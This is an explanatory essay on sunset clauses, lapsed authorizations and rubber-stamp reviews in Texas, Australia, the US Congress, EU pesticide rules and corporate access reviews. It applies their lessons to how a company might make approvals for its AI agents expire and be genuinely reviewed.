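Some states have kept their sunset reviews for decades while closing few agencies. Baugus and Bose attribute this to the balance of power between legislatures and governors. A legislature creates an agency for its own reasons, but the governor's administration runs it day to day, so the agency tends to drift toward what the governor wants. State legislators, most of whom work part-time, could cut the agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and a threat to the whole department is seldom credible.

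A sunset date lets legislators threaten a particular agency they are unhappy with. Texas once let its dental licensing board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that lawmakers would accept. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that with the threat of sunset, "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact." If this is right, a legislature needs to close only enough agencies to keep the threat credible.

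Baugus and Bose had expected legislators to use sunset reviews mainly to extract donations and favors from the industries concerned. They looked for signs of this in the 25 states where information was easy to get. Five had sunset committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four involved legislative leaders, and only one had both features. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and they don't rule out some favor-seeking.

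Of the 15 reviews in their small sample, which they describe as nonscientific, seven ended in renewal with significant changes, five in renewal without them and only two in abolition, while one decision was deferred. Counting only the abolitions as successes would miss most of what the reviewers changed. Likewise, a review achieves something if it keeps the invoice agent but makes it ask before each payment.

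Sunset reviews can also lead to expansion. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used the sunset process to increase government's size and scope. Lawmakers have to pass a bill to keep an agency, and lobbyists can attach their proposals to it. An owner could likewise use the invoice agent's renewal to request access to the customer database, and a busy approver might accept both together. A company can prevent this by allowing renewals only to keep or reduce an agent's permissions and requiring a separate request for anything new.

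### Australia's ten-year limit on regulations

Australia's sunset system is a closer comparison than Texas's for a company with hundreds of agents. Australian ministers and agencies issue detailed rules, called legislative instruments, under acts of parliament. Under a 2003 law, each instrument expires automatically about ten years after registration unless it is exempt. Parliament chose ten years over the shorter periods that some Australian states used because more frequent reviews would have required more resources.

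The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2023) describes several of the system's practical arrangements. All instruments end on either April 1 or October 1. Parliament receives a list of instruments due to end, and departments can sign up for alerts. The Attorney-General can postpone an end date for a limited time, or align several dates so that a department can review related instruments together. By 2017, departments had held only seven of these joint reviews, but they covered more than 120 instruments. A company could similarly review all the agents that use its payment system together, so that the reviewer would need to learn the system only once.

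The first large group of instruments reached its end date in April 2015. An official review in 2017 counted 2,024 instruments that had appeared on the lists. Argument, in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, a 2019 article by a lawyer who had advised the Senate committee that examines such instruments, reports what happened to them:

| Outcome | Instruments | Share of the 2,024 |
|---|---|---|
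| Allowed to expire | 413 | 20% |
| Actively repealed | 340 | 17% |
| Replaced | 462 | 23% |
| None of these | 809 | 40% |

The last row is the total minus the other three rows. It probably includes instruments that had not yet reached their end date, since the lists give advance notice, as well as some with postponed dates or exemptions. The review's summary gives no separate number for postponements. In 2019, Argument found more than 50 instruments on the public register that postponed or altered end dates, and one such instrument can affect the end dates of several others.

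At least 37% of the listed instruments therefore ended without a replacement, far higher than the share of agencies Texas abolished outright. Rules are easier to end than agencies, which have staff and buildings. Many of the instruments had probably stopped having any effect, in which case removing them made the law easier to read but changed little for anyone. These were also the first instruments to go through the process, and some dated from long before 2003, so Australia's figures, too, are mainly evidence about a backlog. Instruments remade in 2015 became due again from 2025, and a second count would better show whether expiry keeps removing unneeded instruments.

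### Renewing without much change

Australia normally requires a formal analysis before the government adopts a regulation with more than minor effects on people or organizations. Because so many instruments were about to expire, it allows a lighter process when a department wants to remake one without significant change. Under the Office of Impact Analysis' *Sunsetting legislative instruments* (2023), the department may do its own assessment. It has to consult the people affected and conclude that the instrument is still necessary and works effectively and efficiently. A senior official then certifies this in a letter, which the government publishes. An instrument that is performing badly needs the full analysis even if the department plans to change nothing.

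This is a sensible compromise for handling many renewals. A named senior person takes responsibility, and outsiders can read what that person signed. But the department that wants to keep the instrument also judges how well it works, and the office supplies a template for the letter. A company using this approach could require the agent's owner to attach something she can't write herself, such as a statement from the colleagues who use the agent's output.

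Australian departments often ran out of time for even a modest review. The official review heard that poor planning sometimes led departments to remake instruments with essentially the same content. Argument's worst example, apart from the Migration Regulations, was a shipping industry safety code that was more than 200 pages long and 17 years old. About a week before it expired, the minister renewed it for two years, unchanged, so that a working group could finish its review. The accompanying explanation was two pages long.

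The Attorney-General's Department, which is responsible for the whole system, did little better. It postponed the end date of its directions on government legal work by a year because a review was under way. By the new date, it still hadn't finished acting on the review. The law didn't allow a second postponement, so the Attorney-General issued new directions three days before the old ones expired and said further updates would follow.

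The Copyright Regulations, at about 135 pages, also got a one-year postponement. The responsible department published a draft in September 2017, consulted many of the people affected, and had new regulations in place by December, more than three months before the deadline. An extension can lead to a real review if somebody uses the time. A company could limit extensions for agents to owners who have already started the review and set a date for finishing it.

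### How large instruments escape

Some instruments have no deadline. The 2003 law exempted 50 types of instrument and allowed the government to add more by regulation. The first such regulation added six classes. By the time a new regulation replaced it, following a reform in 2015, the number had grown to 58. The reform also moved most of the original exemptions from the act, which only parliament could change, to the new regulation, which ministers could amend themselves.

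In 2016, the government used this power to exempt the Migration Regulations 1994, the long and complex rules that determine who can get an Australian visa. They would otherwise have expired on October 1, 2018. The government promised to review them every ten years instead. As Argument points out, nothing required the department to publish the results or change the regulations in response. The accompanying documents gave no reason for the exemption.

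The Senate committee objected to the exemption and gave notice that it might ask the Senate to strike it down, so as to keep that option open. It then exchanged letters with the ministers for most of 2017. The Senate Standing Committee on Regulations and Ordinances' *Monitor 9/17* (2017) still listed the exemption among the matters the committee wanted explained further. In November, the committee restated its concerns but let the exemption stand.

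The immigration minister eventually gave several reasons. Remaking the regulations would be expensive. Switching to new rules could create uncertainty for millions of visa holders and applicants, and for businesses that relied on migrants. The government also amended the regulations several times a year, so he thought they were already up to date.

Argument replies that other departments could say the same about their own complicated rules, and that the reasons are inconsistent because regulations that are already up to date shouldn't cost much to review and remake. The minister's case is stronger than this suggests, since even a careful replacement can create legal doubt about applications already in progress. But a better transition could deal with much of that doubt, and amending one part at a time doesn't require anyone to consider the regulations as a whole.

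Argument had advised the committee during the dispute, so he was close to the events but not neutral. Later events support his fear of a precedent. In August 2017, the government exempted 17 more sets of regulations, including the lengthy Corporations Regulations, arguing that they depended on an agreement with the states and that expiry would create uncertainty for business. In 2019, it exempted regulations under the main employment and workplace safety laws. Argument can't show that the migration decision caused the later exemptions, but the committee had given ministers little reason not to grant them.

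The Law Reform Commission notes that exempting instruments to protect commercial certainty may let large, complex and entrenched ones escape regular review, even though they could benefit most from it. Small instruments may expire because nobody argues for keeping them, as a department would for an important one. A company would probably face similar pressure to exempt its most important agents. The finance director might seek an exemption for an agent that pays suppliers in twelve countries, but the owner of an agent that compiles a weekly newsletter has little reason to ask for one.

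Australia's rules make an exemption especially attractive. A department that remakes an important instrument has to do a full analysis, or at least a consultation and a signed letter. An exemption requires neither. In 2021, a Senate inquiry proposed that only parliament should be able to create exemptions, which ministers could then create by regulation. A government review the next year considered the existing arrangements generally appropriate. A company can remove the incentive to seek exemptions by making them at least as much work as a renewal. It could also put an end date on each exemption.

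However, reviewing a large item all at once can be a burden. According to Argument, a rewrite of Australia's civil aviation safety regulations, which have been exempt from expiry since 2003, was expected to take two years and was still unfinished after more than twenty. The government reviewed the Corporations Regulations one subject at a time and gave this as a reason for exempting them, but the same approach could work with expiry. If an agent handles invoices, refunds and expense claims, the company could give the agent's permissions for each task a different end date and review one task's permissions every four months.

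## Authorizations that expire on paper while the activity continues

Australia's Migration Regulations escaped expiry because the government exempted them. A permission can also keep working after its end date without an exemption. An expiry date only takes effect if some system or person refuses to act on the expired permission. The enforcement point is where that refusal happens. A train ticket that expired yesterday still gets its holder to work if nobody checks it. A ticket barrier that reads the date is an enforcement point, and so is a conductor, although a conductor may be too busy to check or may let the passenger travel anyway.

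Many US federal programs have two end dates, one that officials must obey and another that Congress regularly ignores.

### How Congress separates permission from money

Congress usually funds a program through two kinds of law. An authorization sets up an agency or program and defines what it may do. An appropriation lets the agency spend money, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization provides no money by itself. Many include a clause, called an authorization of appropriations, that guides later decisions about how much to provide, but it often covers only a few years.

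Suppose Congress creates a river-monitoring program in 2015 and authorizes $20 million a year for it through 2020. In 2021, the law that created the program is still in force, but its funding authorization has expired. If Congress appropriates another $20 million that year, the monitoring continues.

House rules are supposed to prevent this. A general appropriations bill may not fund anything "not previously authorized by law", and a lapsed authorization doesn't count. There is a narrow exception for public works already in progress. Any member can raise a point of order against an item in the bill. The bill's manager must then show a current authorization, and if there is none, the item comes out.

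A single member can use this rule to remove the money, but the House can waive it before debate begins, for one item or for the whole bill. The House "almost always" does so, a practice that dates from about 1947, according to *Spending on Unauthorized Programs* (Tollestrup, 2016). The rule therefore mainly restricts amendments that members propose during debate. The Senate's version is weaker still, because it applies mostly to amendments from individual senators.

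After an appropriation becomes law, the missing authorization rarely matters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, holds that the appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization", so the agency can spend the money. Even a law requiring prior authorization changes little. The act that created the Department of Energy requires Congress to authorize the department's appropriations every year, but Saturno notes that an unauthorized appropriation would be just as valid, because Congress is free to depart from its earlier instructions.

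The House adopted the rule in 1837 to keep policy arguments from delaying bills that funded the government, not to end programs. Most authorizations were permanent then, and an estimated 95% of programs still had long-term or indefinite ones at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, about a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. Committees had added end dates partly to encourage closer review, but they relied on the 1837 rule to enforce those dates, and the House was already waiving it.

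An expired appropriation has a much larger effect than an expired authorization. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, so much of the government shut down when appropriations lapsed in the fall of 2025. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to radio and television stations. Its authorization expired in 1996, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026), but it operated for almost 30 more years. It voted to close in January 2026, after Congress had canceled its funding the previous summer.

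### What the budget office counts

The Congressional Budget Office reports every year on expired authorizations of appropriations. The latest edition, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), came out in August. The table compares it with the editions for 2021, 2024 and 2025. Federal fiscal years start on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Expired before the year began | Of these, linked to money for that year | Amount |
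|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,068 | 402 | $432 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The number of expired authorizations rose by 35% in five years, and another 308 were due to expire during fiscal 2026. The money tied to them has fallen slightly since 2024. The budget office warns that comparisons between editions show only broad trends, because its analysts must judge what counts as a separate authorization and which money belongs to it.

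Expired entries accumulate because they stay on the list until Congress renews, repeals or replaces them. Of those on the 2024 list, 49% had expired at least ten years earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980.

Most of the money goes to a few large programs, with 24 laws accounting for $470 billion of the $516 billion in 2024. The largest item in the budget office's 2024 tables is $119 billion linked to a 1996 law on veterans' health care. NASA's authorization had also expired. Few people would end veterans' health care or close NASA, so the total is little help in judging whether Congress is paying for things nobody wants.

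In the 2026 figures, 935 expired authorizations have no money linked to them. Some of these programs may have ended, and others may get money under a description the analysts couldn't match. *Expiration of Authorizations of Programs* (2022), a report by the House's Office of the Clerk, describes "significant challenges" in making a complete list of federal programs and their end dates.

If a company's registry lists an "invoice agent" but its accounting system lists an account called "svc-fin-07", nobody can tell which account to close when the agent's approval ends. Both records should carry the same identifier from the day the company creates the agent.

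### Why "unauthorized" overstates the case

Critics call these "zombie programs". The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* argues that they continue without meaningful review and that Congress largely ignores the budget office's warnings. The complaint about Congress is fair, but the name suggests that the programs have no legal right to exist, when they usually do.

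GAO's *Federal Budget* (2025) examined 17 agencies that received about 90% of federal appropriations in 2023 and found that all of them had a permanent authorization. It also notes that neither the Constitution nor any general law requires a separate authorization of appropriations before Congress provides money. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has a permanent legal basis even though a funding clause for its health care has lapsed. A lapsed clause like this is more like an overdue review than an expired permission.

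Letting these clauses lapse also has a reasonable defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* states that Congress can extend a program just by giving it new money, unless the underlying law forbids this. Elected representatives then decide every year whether to continue the program, more often than a five-year reauthorization would require.

Strict enforcement would also stop needed work for reasons unrelated to its value. Tollestrup notes that an authorization may lapse because the responsible committee sees no need for changes, because support has faded, or because members can't agree on reforms. The appropriations committees can't fix this themselves, since other committees write the authorizations. If the appropriations committees withheld the money, an agency could still have legal duties but no means to carry them out.

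But legislators can vote for the money without considering the program. RealClearInvestigations notes that the funding often sits in spending packages thousands of pages long. The National Taxpayers Union supports a House bill that would phase out money for unauthorized programs over three years. This would give expiration dates more force without stopping programs abruptly, though a later Congress could still fund them.

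The defense is convincing for veterans' health care, which would attract attention with or without an end date, but weaker for a small grant program that nobody has discussed since 1994. Tolerating both lapses also leads people to ignore expiry, because it applies equally to essential services and forgotten ones.

A manager who approves the yearly software budget could similarly claim to have renewed the invoice agent. The approval counts as a decision to renew if the agent has its own line in the budget and the manager knows what it does, but not if the agent's $40 a month is an unlisted part of a $90,000 cloud bill. If a company wants certain agents to continue past their expiry dates, it should say so when it approves them. Otherwise its registry will fill up with expired entries for agents that everyone knows are still running.

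### How Europe keeps extending pesticide approvals

Congress lets authorizations expire while the activity continues, but the European Union's pesticide regulators have more often postponed the expiry date. Under EU law, companies can sell a pesticide only if the European Commission has approved its active substance, the ingredient that acts on the pest or weed. The first approval generally lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025).

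Expiry would matter here, because products need an approved substance to stay on the market. The law therefore lets the Commission temporarily extend an approval if the review runs late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, so that a manufacturer that applied on time doesn't lose its product because regulators are slow.

These extensions became routine. By the end of 2022, the Commission had extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate four times, of boscalid five times and of dimoxystrobin six times. In 2021, a single regulation extended the approvals of nine substances, including dimoxystrobin, according to *PAN Europe v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

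Three environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider the extensions. It refused, so they went to the EU's General Court, which ruled in their favor on November 19, 2025. The judges held that an extension is exceptional and that the Commission may not grant one automatically or systematically. The Commission must assess each case individually and extend the approval only for as long as the review needs. Even if the authorities caused delays, it must also check whether the applicant contributed, for example by submitting poor data.

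The judges also rejected the Commission's habit of repeatedly granting short extensions. These can keep a substance approved for longer than a single long extension would, even though they may seem more cautious. Suppose a review needs another 30 months and the Commission extends the approval by a year three times. The substance stays approved for 36 months, and nobody has to estimate how long the review will take. A single 30-month extension could also turn out to be wrong, but it gives outsiders an estimate to check.

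The rulings annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider but did not take any pesticide off the market. By then, the EU had already decided, in 2023, not to renew dimoxystrobin's approval after repeatedly extending it, as PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) recounts. This case doesn't show whether most extended substances would fail a review, and nobody can know that until the reviews are finished.

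PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the dimoxystrobin case, complains in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that the Commission has kept proposing extensions for numerous substances. The Commission now justifies them case by case, as the judges asked, at least in form. Whether much has changed depends on how specific its reasons are.

On December 16, 2025, less than a month after the rulings, the Commission also proposed changing the law so that many approvals would have no end date. According to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026), the proposal is part of a package meant to cut administrative costs by roughly 25% to 35%, and the Commission argues that indefinite approval would let regulators concentrate on the riskier substances.

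A compromise text discussed by member states earlier in 2026 kept a 15-year limit on first approvals but removed it for low-risk substances, according to Agence Europe. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on September 30, according to *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Sandin reported on November 25, in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (2026), that the European Parliament has had trouble finding a compromise and has postponed a decisive vote. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing time limits remain in force.

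The Commission's proposal has some merit. If regulators can't review everything on time, an openly unlimited approval for a harmless substance is more honest than a tenth extension. A company can have the same problem. If it gives 300 agents one-year approvals but has time for only 200 reviews a year, it will review each agent about every 18 months on average, whatever dates the registry shows. Unless it adds reviewers, retires some agents or gives low-risk agents longer approvals, it will have to keep granting extensions.

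The General Court's conditions would make a good rule for those extensions. If the review of the invoice agent is late, the company could extend the approval once, for as long as the rest of the review should take. It could refuse if the owner caused the delay by not handing over the agent's records, because otherwise an owner who expects a bad review has a reason to be slow.

### The invoice agent under two designs

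Suppose the invoice agent's approval expires on March 31 and nobody has renewed it. In the first design, the company keeps a registry of agents that isn't connected to the accounting system.

1. At midnight, the agent's entry in the registry turns red, and the registry emails the analyst, who changed departments in September.
2. At two in the morning on April 1, the schedule starts the agent, which presents its token to the accounting system.
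3. The accounting system checks that the token is genuine, finds that it is, and lets the agent in.
4. The agent places 31 payments in the queue. A colleague who has never seen the registry releases them after breakfast.

The company now has an accurate record that the agent is running without approval. To stop the agent, someone has to notice the red entry, have the authority to revoke the token, and be willing to explain to suppliers why their payments are late. A member of Congress who reads the budget office's list and considers raising a point of order is in a similar position, but the House has usually already waived the rule.

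In the second design, the token itself expires at the end of March 31, and the accounting system checks the date on every request. At two in the morning the system rejects the token, so no payments enter the queue. The colleague finds the queue empty and asks why. This works even if nobody noticed the expiry date in advance, and anyone who wants the agent working again has to get someone to reauthorize it.

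The second design still has gaps because each system the agent uses enforces expiry separately. The mailbox, for example, may accept a different token that expires later, so the agent could keep reading invoices and writing to suppliers about payments it can no longer make.

The service that issues tokens matters even more. If it gives a new token to any agent that requests one, the accounting system will accept a valid date every night and never refuse the agent. The issuer should therefore check the registry first, and issue a token only if an accountable person has approved the agent for that date. The red entry then blocks new tokens. The company also has to decide what the issuer does when it can't reach the registry. Refusing is safer for an agent that makes payments, but not for one that monitors a hospital's oxygen supply.

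Companies can easily test whether their systems enforce expiry dates. They can create a harmless test agent whose approval ends the next day, then try its tokens on every system the day after it ends. Any system that still accepts the tokens is not enforcing the expiry date, even if it is documented as doing so.

### How a real expiry becomes nominal

Even a system that reliably refuses expired tokens can end up stopping nothing. There are at least four ways this happens.

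Bulk extension is the easiest way to keep authorizations from expiring. On March 30, an administrator sees that the authorizations of 40 agents are about to expire and that nobody has reviewed most of the agents. She selects them all and adds a year. The accounting system still checks the dates correctly, but they no longer reflect anyone's judgment about a particular agent. The Commission's regulation for nine pesticides carried the same risk. A company could let administrators shorten approvals in bulk but require them to extend each one separately and give a reason.

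Emergency waivers begin with a real problem, such as an agent's token expiring during the month-end close. An engineer turns off the date check in the accounting system so that the accounts department can finish. This lets in every other expired agent as well, and after the close nobody has a pressing reason to turn the check back on. A waiver should cover one agent, expire automatically within days, and be approved by somebody who doesn't need the agent. In the House, by contrast, the majority that wants to pass a spending bill also votes on whether to waive the rule.

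When agents share credentials, the accounting system can't identify which one is making a request. Suppose the invoice agent, whose approval has expired, shares the account "finance-automation" with three agents approved until September. The company can close the account, which also stops the three approved agents, or leave it open and let the invoice agent continue. It will almost certainly leave it open. Shared accounts are common, so many companies probably can't enforce an end date for a single agent until they give that agent its own credential.

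Permanent exemptions remove the end date. Australia's ministers had to create theirs in public, but a company can exempt an agent without anyone deciding to, because an engineer tired of renewing a token may issue one that never expires. Any end date the registry gives the agent has no effect on what that token can do. A company can find these cases by listing every token that outlasts its agent's approval, starting with those that never expire.

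## Reviews that approve everything

The administrator who extends 40 agents' authorizations by a year at once makes no judgment about any of them, and a manager who opens the same 40 entries one by one and clicks "approve" each time may not either. The registry would show 40 reauthorizations, each with a name and a date, and an auditor couldn't easily distinguish them from careful decisions.

### How a review differs from a signature

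A review is a formality unless the reviewer can refuse approval and bases the decision on evidence about the particular agent.

A reviewer has to be able to refuse a renewal in practice as well as on the form. If the invoice agent's renewal request reaches the manager on the afternoon of March 31, and nobody in the department remembers how to match invoices by hand, he can't realistically say no. He needs to see the request weeks earlier, with the authority to stop the agent and another way to pay suppliers. He should also be able to refuse in part, for instance by renewing the agent with fewer permissions.

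A review needs evidence that could change the reviewer's answer, such as the number of payments that colleagues released, rather than a count of successful runs. A simple check is to ask the reviewer, before he opens the file, what he would have to find in it to refuse. If he can't think of anything, he will sign regardless of what the file contains.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If a company needs 98 of its 100 agents, a careful reviewer will approve 98 of them. To judge the reviewers, the company has to know roughly how many agents they should have refused, and it rarely does.

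### Why reviewers approve by habit

The closest well-studied process to an agent renewal is the access review, in which managers periodically confirm that employees still need their permissions. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists in Germany what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive. Their estimates averaged 22.8%, but managers revoked 1.2% of permissions in a real review that the paper cites.

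That review took place at a large European company, which asked 855 reviewers for 71,464 decisions. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the specialists were guessing about organizations in general. The company also repeated its review every quarter, so earlier rounds may already have removed the most obviously unneeded permissions. Still, it would have to have unusually few unneeded permissions left to explain a nineteenfold difference.

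Volume is the usual explanation. If a company has 2,000 agents and reviews each one twice a year for 30 minutes, the work takes

2,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 2,000 hours a year

Reviewing 2,000 agents every six months, at half an hour each, is about one full-time job, which a company with that many agents can probably afford. But the work usually falls on managers who have other things to do. If 40 managers share it equally, each has 50 agents to review every six months, which should take 25 hours. A manager who sets aside a four-hour afternoon has less than five minutes for each agent.

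Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 855 reviewers averaged only 84 decisions each, although some must have had many more. Many reviewers also don't know enough to refuse. At the same company, two employees had left during the previous month. Their manager knew and marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who hadn't heard approved four of their other permissions. A reviewer who doesn't recognize an agent called "svc-fin-07" is in a similar position, and approving it seems safer than breaking something.

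Reviewers also have more to fear from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice a mistaken removal and hold the reviewer alone responsible. A mistaken approval may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved the same item earlier shares the blame. If the manager mistakenly refuses to renew the invoice agent, suppliers will call him within days, but probably nobody will ever mention a needless renewal.

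Owners who review their own agents have further reasons to approve them. The analyst knows better than anyone what her agent does, but she built it to save herself work and would have to do that work again if it stopped. She may also feel that refusing to renew it would mean admitting she should have retired it months ago.

Reviewing more often can make these problems worse. Many managers don't take part in access reviews because they don't regard them as their real job, and a review with too few participants can fail an audit. According to Baumer and colleagues, some organizations that need only a yearly review therefore run one every quarter, hoping that enough people will respond. This gives managers four times as many requests.

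### Budgets that start from zero

Governments have tried a much more demanding kind of review, called zero-based budgeting. Most budgeting starts from last year's figure and concentrates on changes to it. Under zero-based budgeting, agencies have to justify each program's whole budget as if the program didn't yet exist. In principle, officials can refuse any program in any year.

In the spring of 1962, the US Department of Agriculture set aside its usual budgeting method and evaluated all its programs at once, hoping to find some that were continuing only through inertia. *Comprehensive versus incremental budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (Wildavsky and Hammann, 1967) concluded that officials collected a great deal of information that had no significant effect on their decisions. Comparing every program with every other was more than anyone could manage. Politics also ruled out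 many options, so officials were writing justifications for programs they had no power to end.

Jimmy Carter introduced zero-based budgeting in Georgia as governor and brought it to the federal government as president in 1977. *The Road from ZBB* (1978) called it a remarkable success in one respect, because agencies throughout the government adopted it quickly and made it more than an attachment to the normal budget. But the budget for fiscal 1979 was about the same as the old method would have produced. Spending was due to grow by $40 billion, all but $8 billion of it from mandatory increases for inflation and workload.

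Even with a similar total, the reviews may have led officials to move money between programs or taught them something useful about those programs. But the early evidence came largely from the people under review. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* covered ten departments and six agencies, which together had 74% of a $560 billion budget, and relied on what they had told the White House budget office. An agency that has just spent months on thousands of forms has reason both to complain about the work and to claim it did the work well.

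Later critics were harsher. The subtitle of *A Zero-Based Look At Zero-Base Budgeting* (1980) says the method failed in state governments and Washington was duplicating those failures. The Mercatus Center's *A Process for Examining the Budget of an Agency* describes federal budgeting as starting from the opposite premise to zero-base budgeting, that programs should generally continue and the main question is how much money each gets.

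A company that requires a full written justification for every agent every year could easily repeat this experience. Owners would produce 2,000 documents, and the approvers would not have time to compare them and, for many agents, could not realistically refuse. Texas's sunset reviews avoid part of the problem by examining only about 11 agencies a year. A company could similarly put most of its effort into reviewing the agents it might stop or restrict.

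### Experiments with access reviews

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) tested whether better software leads to better access reviews. They began by interviewing people about what makes the reviews hard. Interviewees mentioned scale, technical complexity, frequency, human errors and exceptional cases. The researchers concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the employee's job and how that person's access has changed over time.

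They then designed a new interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of the seven tasks. Accuracy improved in only one task and got worse in another. This suggests that a clearer screen mainly helps people finish sooner. Companies that adopt one shouldn't assume their reviewers are catching more mistakes.

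Baumer and colleagues tested how preselected answers affect permission reviews. They asked 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to act as a marketing manager and review 160 permissions, 80 of which were excessive. A short document described each team's work, so participants had enough information to get every answer right. The researchers randomly assigned them to forms with no answer selected, "approve" preselected, or "remove" preselected.

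| Form | Average time | Permissions kept (correct share: 50%) | Kept permissions that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing preselected | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| "Approve" preselected | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| "Remove" preselected | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Even the people without a preselected answer kept about a quarter of the excessive permissions, although they had all the information they needed and nobody would blame them for a mistake. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people may simply prefer to leave things as they are, but the experiment can't confirm this.

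Preselecting "remove" led people to remove more permissions but did not make their choices more accurate. They removed more of the permissions employees needed, and the permissions they kept were no more likely to be needed than those kept in the other groups. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but 34 people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

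This result is compatible with letting agents stop when nobody decides. Participants in the experiment reviewed every item, so the preselected answer could only influence a decision they were already making. An expiry date matters most when no one looks at the agent. But a company shouldn't expect better judgment just because it preselects "retire" on the renewal form.

In one way, the participants had an easier task than real managers, who seldom have a document that settles every case. They also had less at stake. Two of the researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment, but they report clearly that preselection didn't improve accuracy.

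### Approvals for government computer systems

The US government has formally approved computer systems for decades. A federal agency needs an "authority to operate" for each system, in which a senior official accepts the risk of running it. Agencies used to renew these authorizations at least every three years. Before each renewal, staff documented and assessed the system's security controls, and then the official signed.

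The documents described the system at one moment, and a system can change a lot in three years. FedScoop's *OMB issues long-awaited draft update to its A-130 IT policy circular* described the new rules proposed by the White House's Office of Management and Budget as continuing a move away from "static, paper-based security documentation". The final version came out in July 2016. Scott, Shelanski and colleagues (2016), the officials who announced it, said it marked a shift from seeing security and privacy requirements as "compliance exercises" to treating them as part of continuous risk management.

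The old deadlines also did not reliably stop systems whose approvals had run out. In 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down.

The 2016 policy lets agencies replace fixed renewals with "ongoing authorization". Under OMB's definition, an official keeps receiving information about a system's security and decides, at agreed intervals or after particular events, whether the risk of running it is still acceptable. A full reauthorization then usually follows an event that pushes the risk above the agreed level. To switch a system to this arrangement, an agency needs a robust monitoring program and the responsible official's approval.

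For the invoice agent, this might mean that the manager sees a monthly summary of its permissions, model and payments. In June, the new permission to queue small payments without asking would trigger a fresh decision, nine months before the old approval ran out. This improves on a yearly form, but it depends on someone having decided in advance which events matter and on the manager reading the summaries. If he files them unread, ongoing authorization amounts to automatic renewal.

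The new policy could also become a checklist like the old one. A critic quoted in Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* warned that this would happen if auditors still expected agencies to meet every requirement in the government's standard catalog of security controls. Reviewers tend to concentrate on whatever auditors check. If an auditor asks only whether all 2,000 agents have a signed renewal, managers will make sure each one has it.

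Monitoring may well detect the accounts of former users, but somebody still has to close them. In July 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs published its latest yearly security audit, VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). According to FedScoop, the audit found that the department had not consistently disabled former users' accounts. The department rejected the findings and all 19 recommendations, arguing that many findings didn't fully account for the controls and monitoring it already had.

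Federal authorizations also cover less than an agent's renewal should. The official decides whether a system's risk is acceptable. An invoice agent with nothing left to match might pass easily, because it is secure and does almost nothing. Whoever reviews an agent for renewal should therefore also check whether anyone still needs it.

### Review in public descriptions of agents

People who describe AI agents often promise human review without explaining it. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document showed that the system had certain functions.

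| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the work | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

Each of the last two rows excludes one document that was out of scope. The large "partial" column shows the problem best. Many documents mentioned human review or validation but didn't specify when it happened or what evidence the reviewer would see. The coding rules counted a general statement that a human was "in the loop" as only partial unless the document specified which actions needed review and when.

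Shi and DiFranzo caution that the counts reflect only public information, not how common these controls are in practice. A company may have a careful process that it has never published, and researchers writing about a new coding agent have little reason to describe one. They chose documents for their technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did most of the coding of those documents.

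Most of these checks concern an agent's individual actions, whereas a renewal is a decision about whether to keep the agent. The same vagueness would be just as harmful in a renewal policy. For example, "The owner reviews each agent annually" doesn't specify what the owner looks at, who checks her conclusion or what happens if she decides against renewal.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

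The most obvious improvement seems to be putting evidence of use on the form. The renewal page for the invoice agent could show how many of its payments colleagues released each month, which permissions it used and what has changed since the last approval. Baumer's specialists expected extra information to help reviewers who don't know the items well, as long as there isn't too much detail. That was only a prediction, and the AuthzMap results are a reason for caution. Neither that study nor the preselection experiment isolated the effect of showing whether anyone had used a permission.

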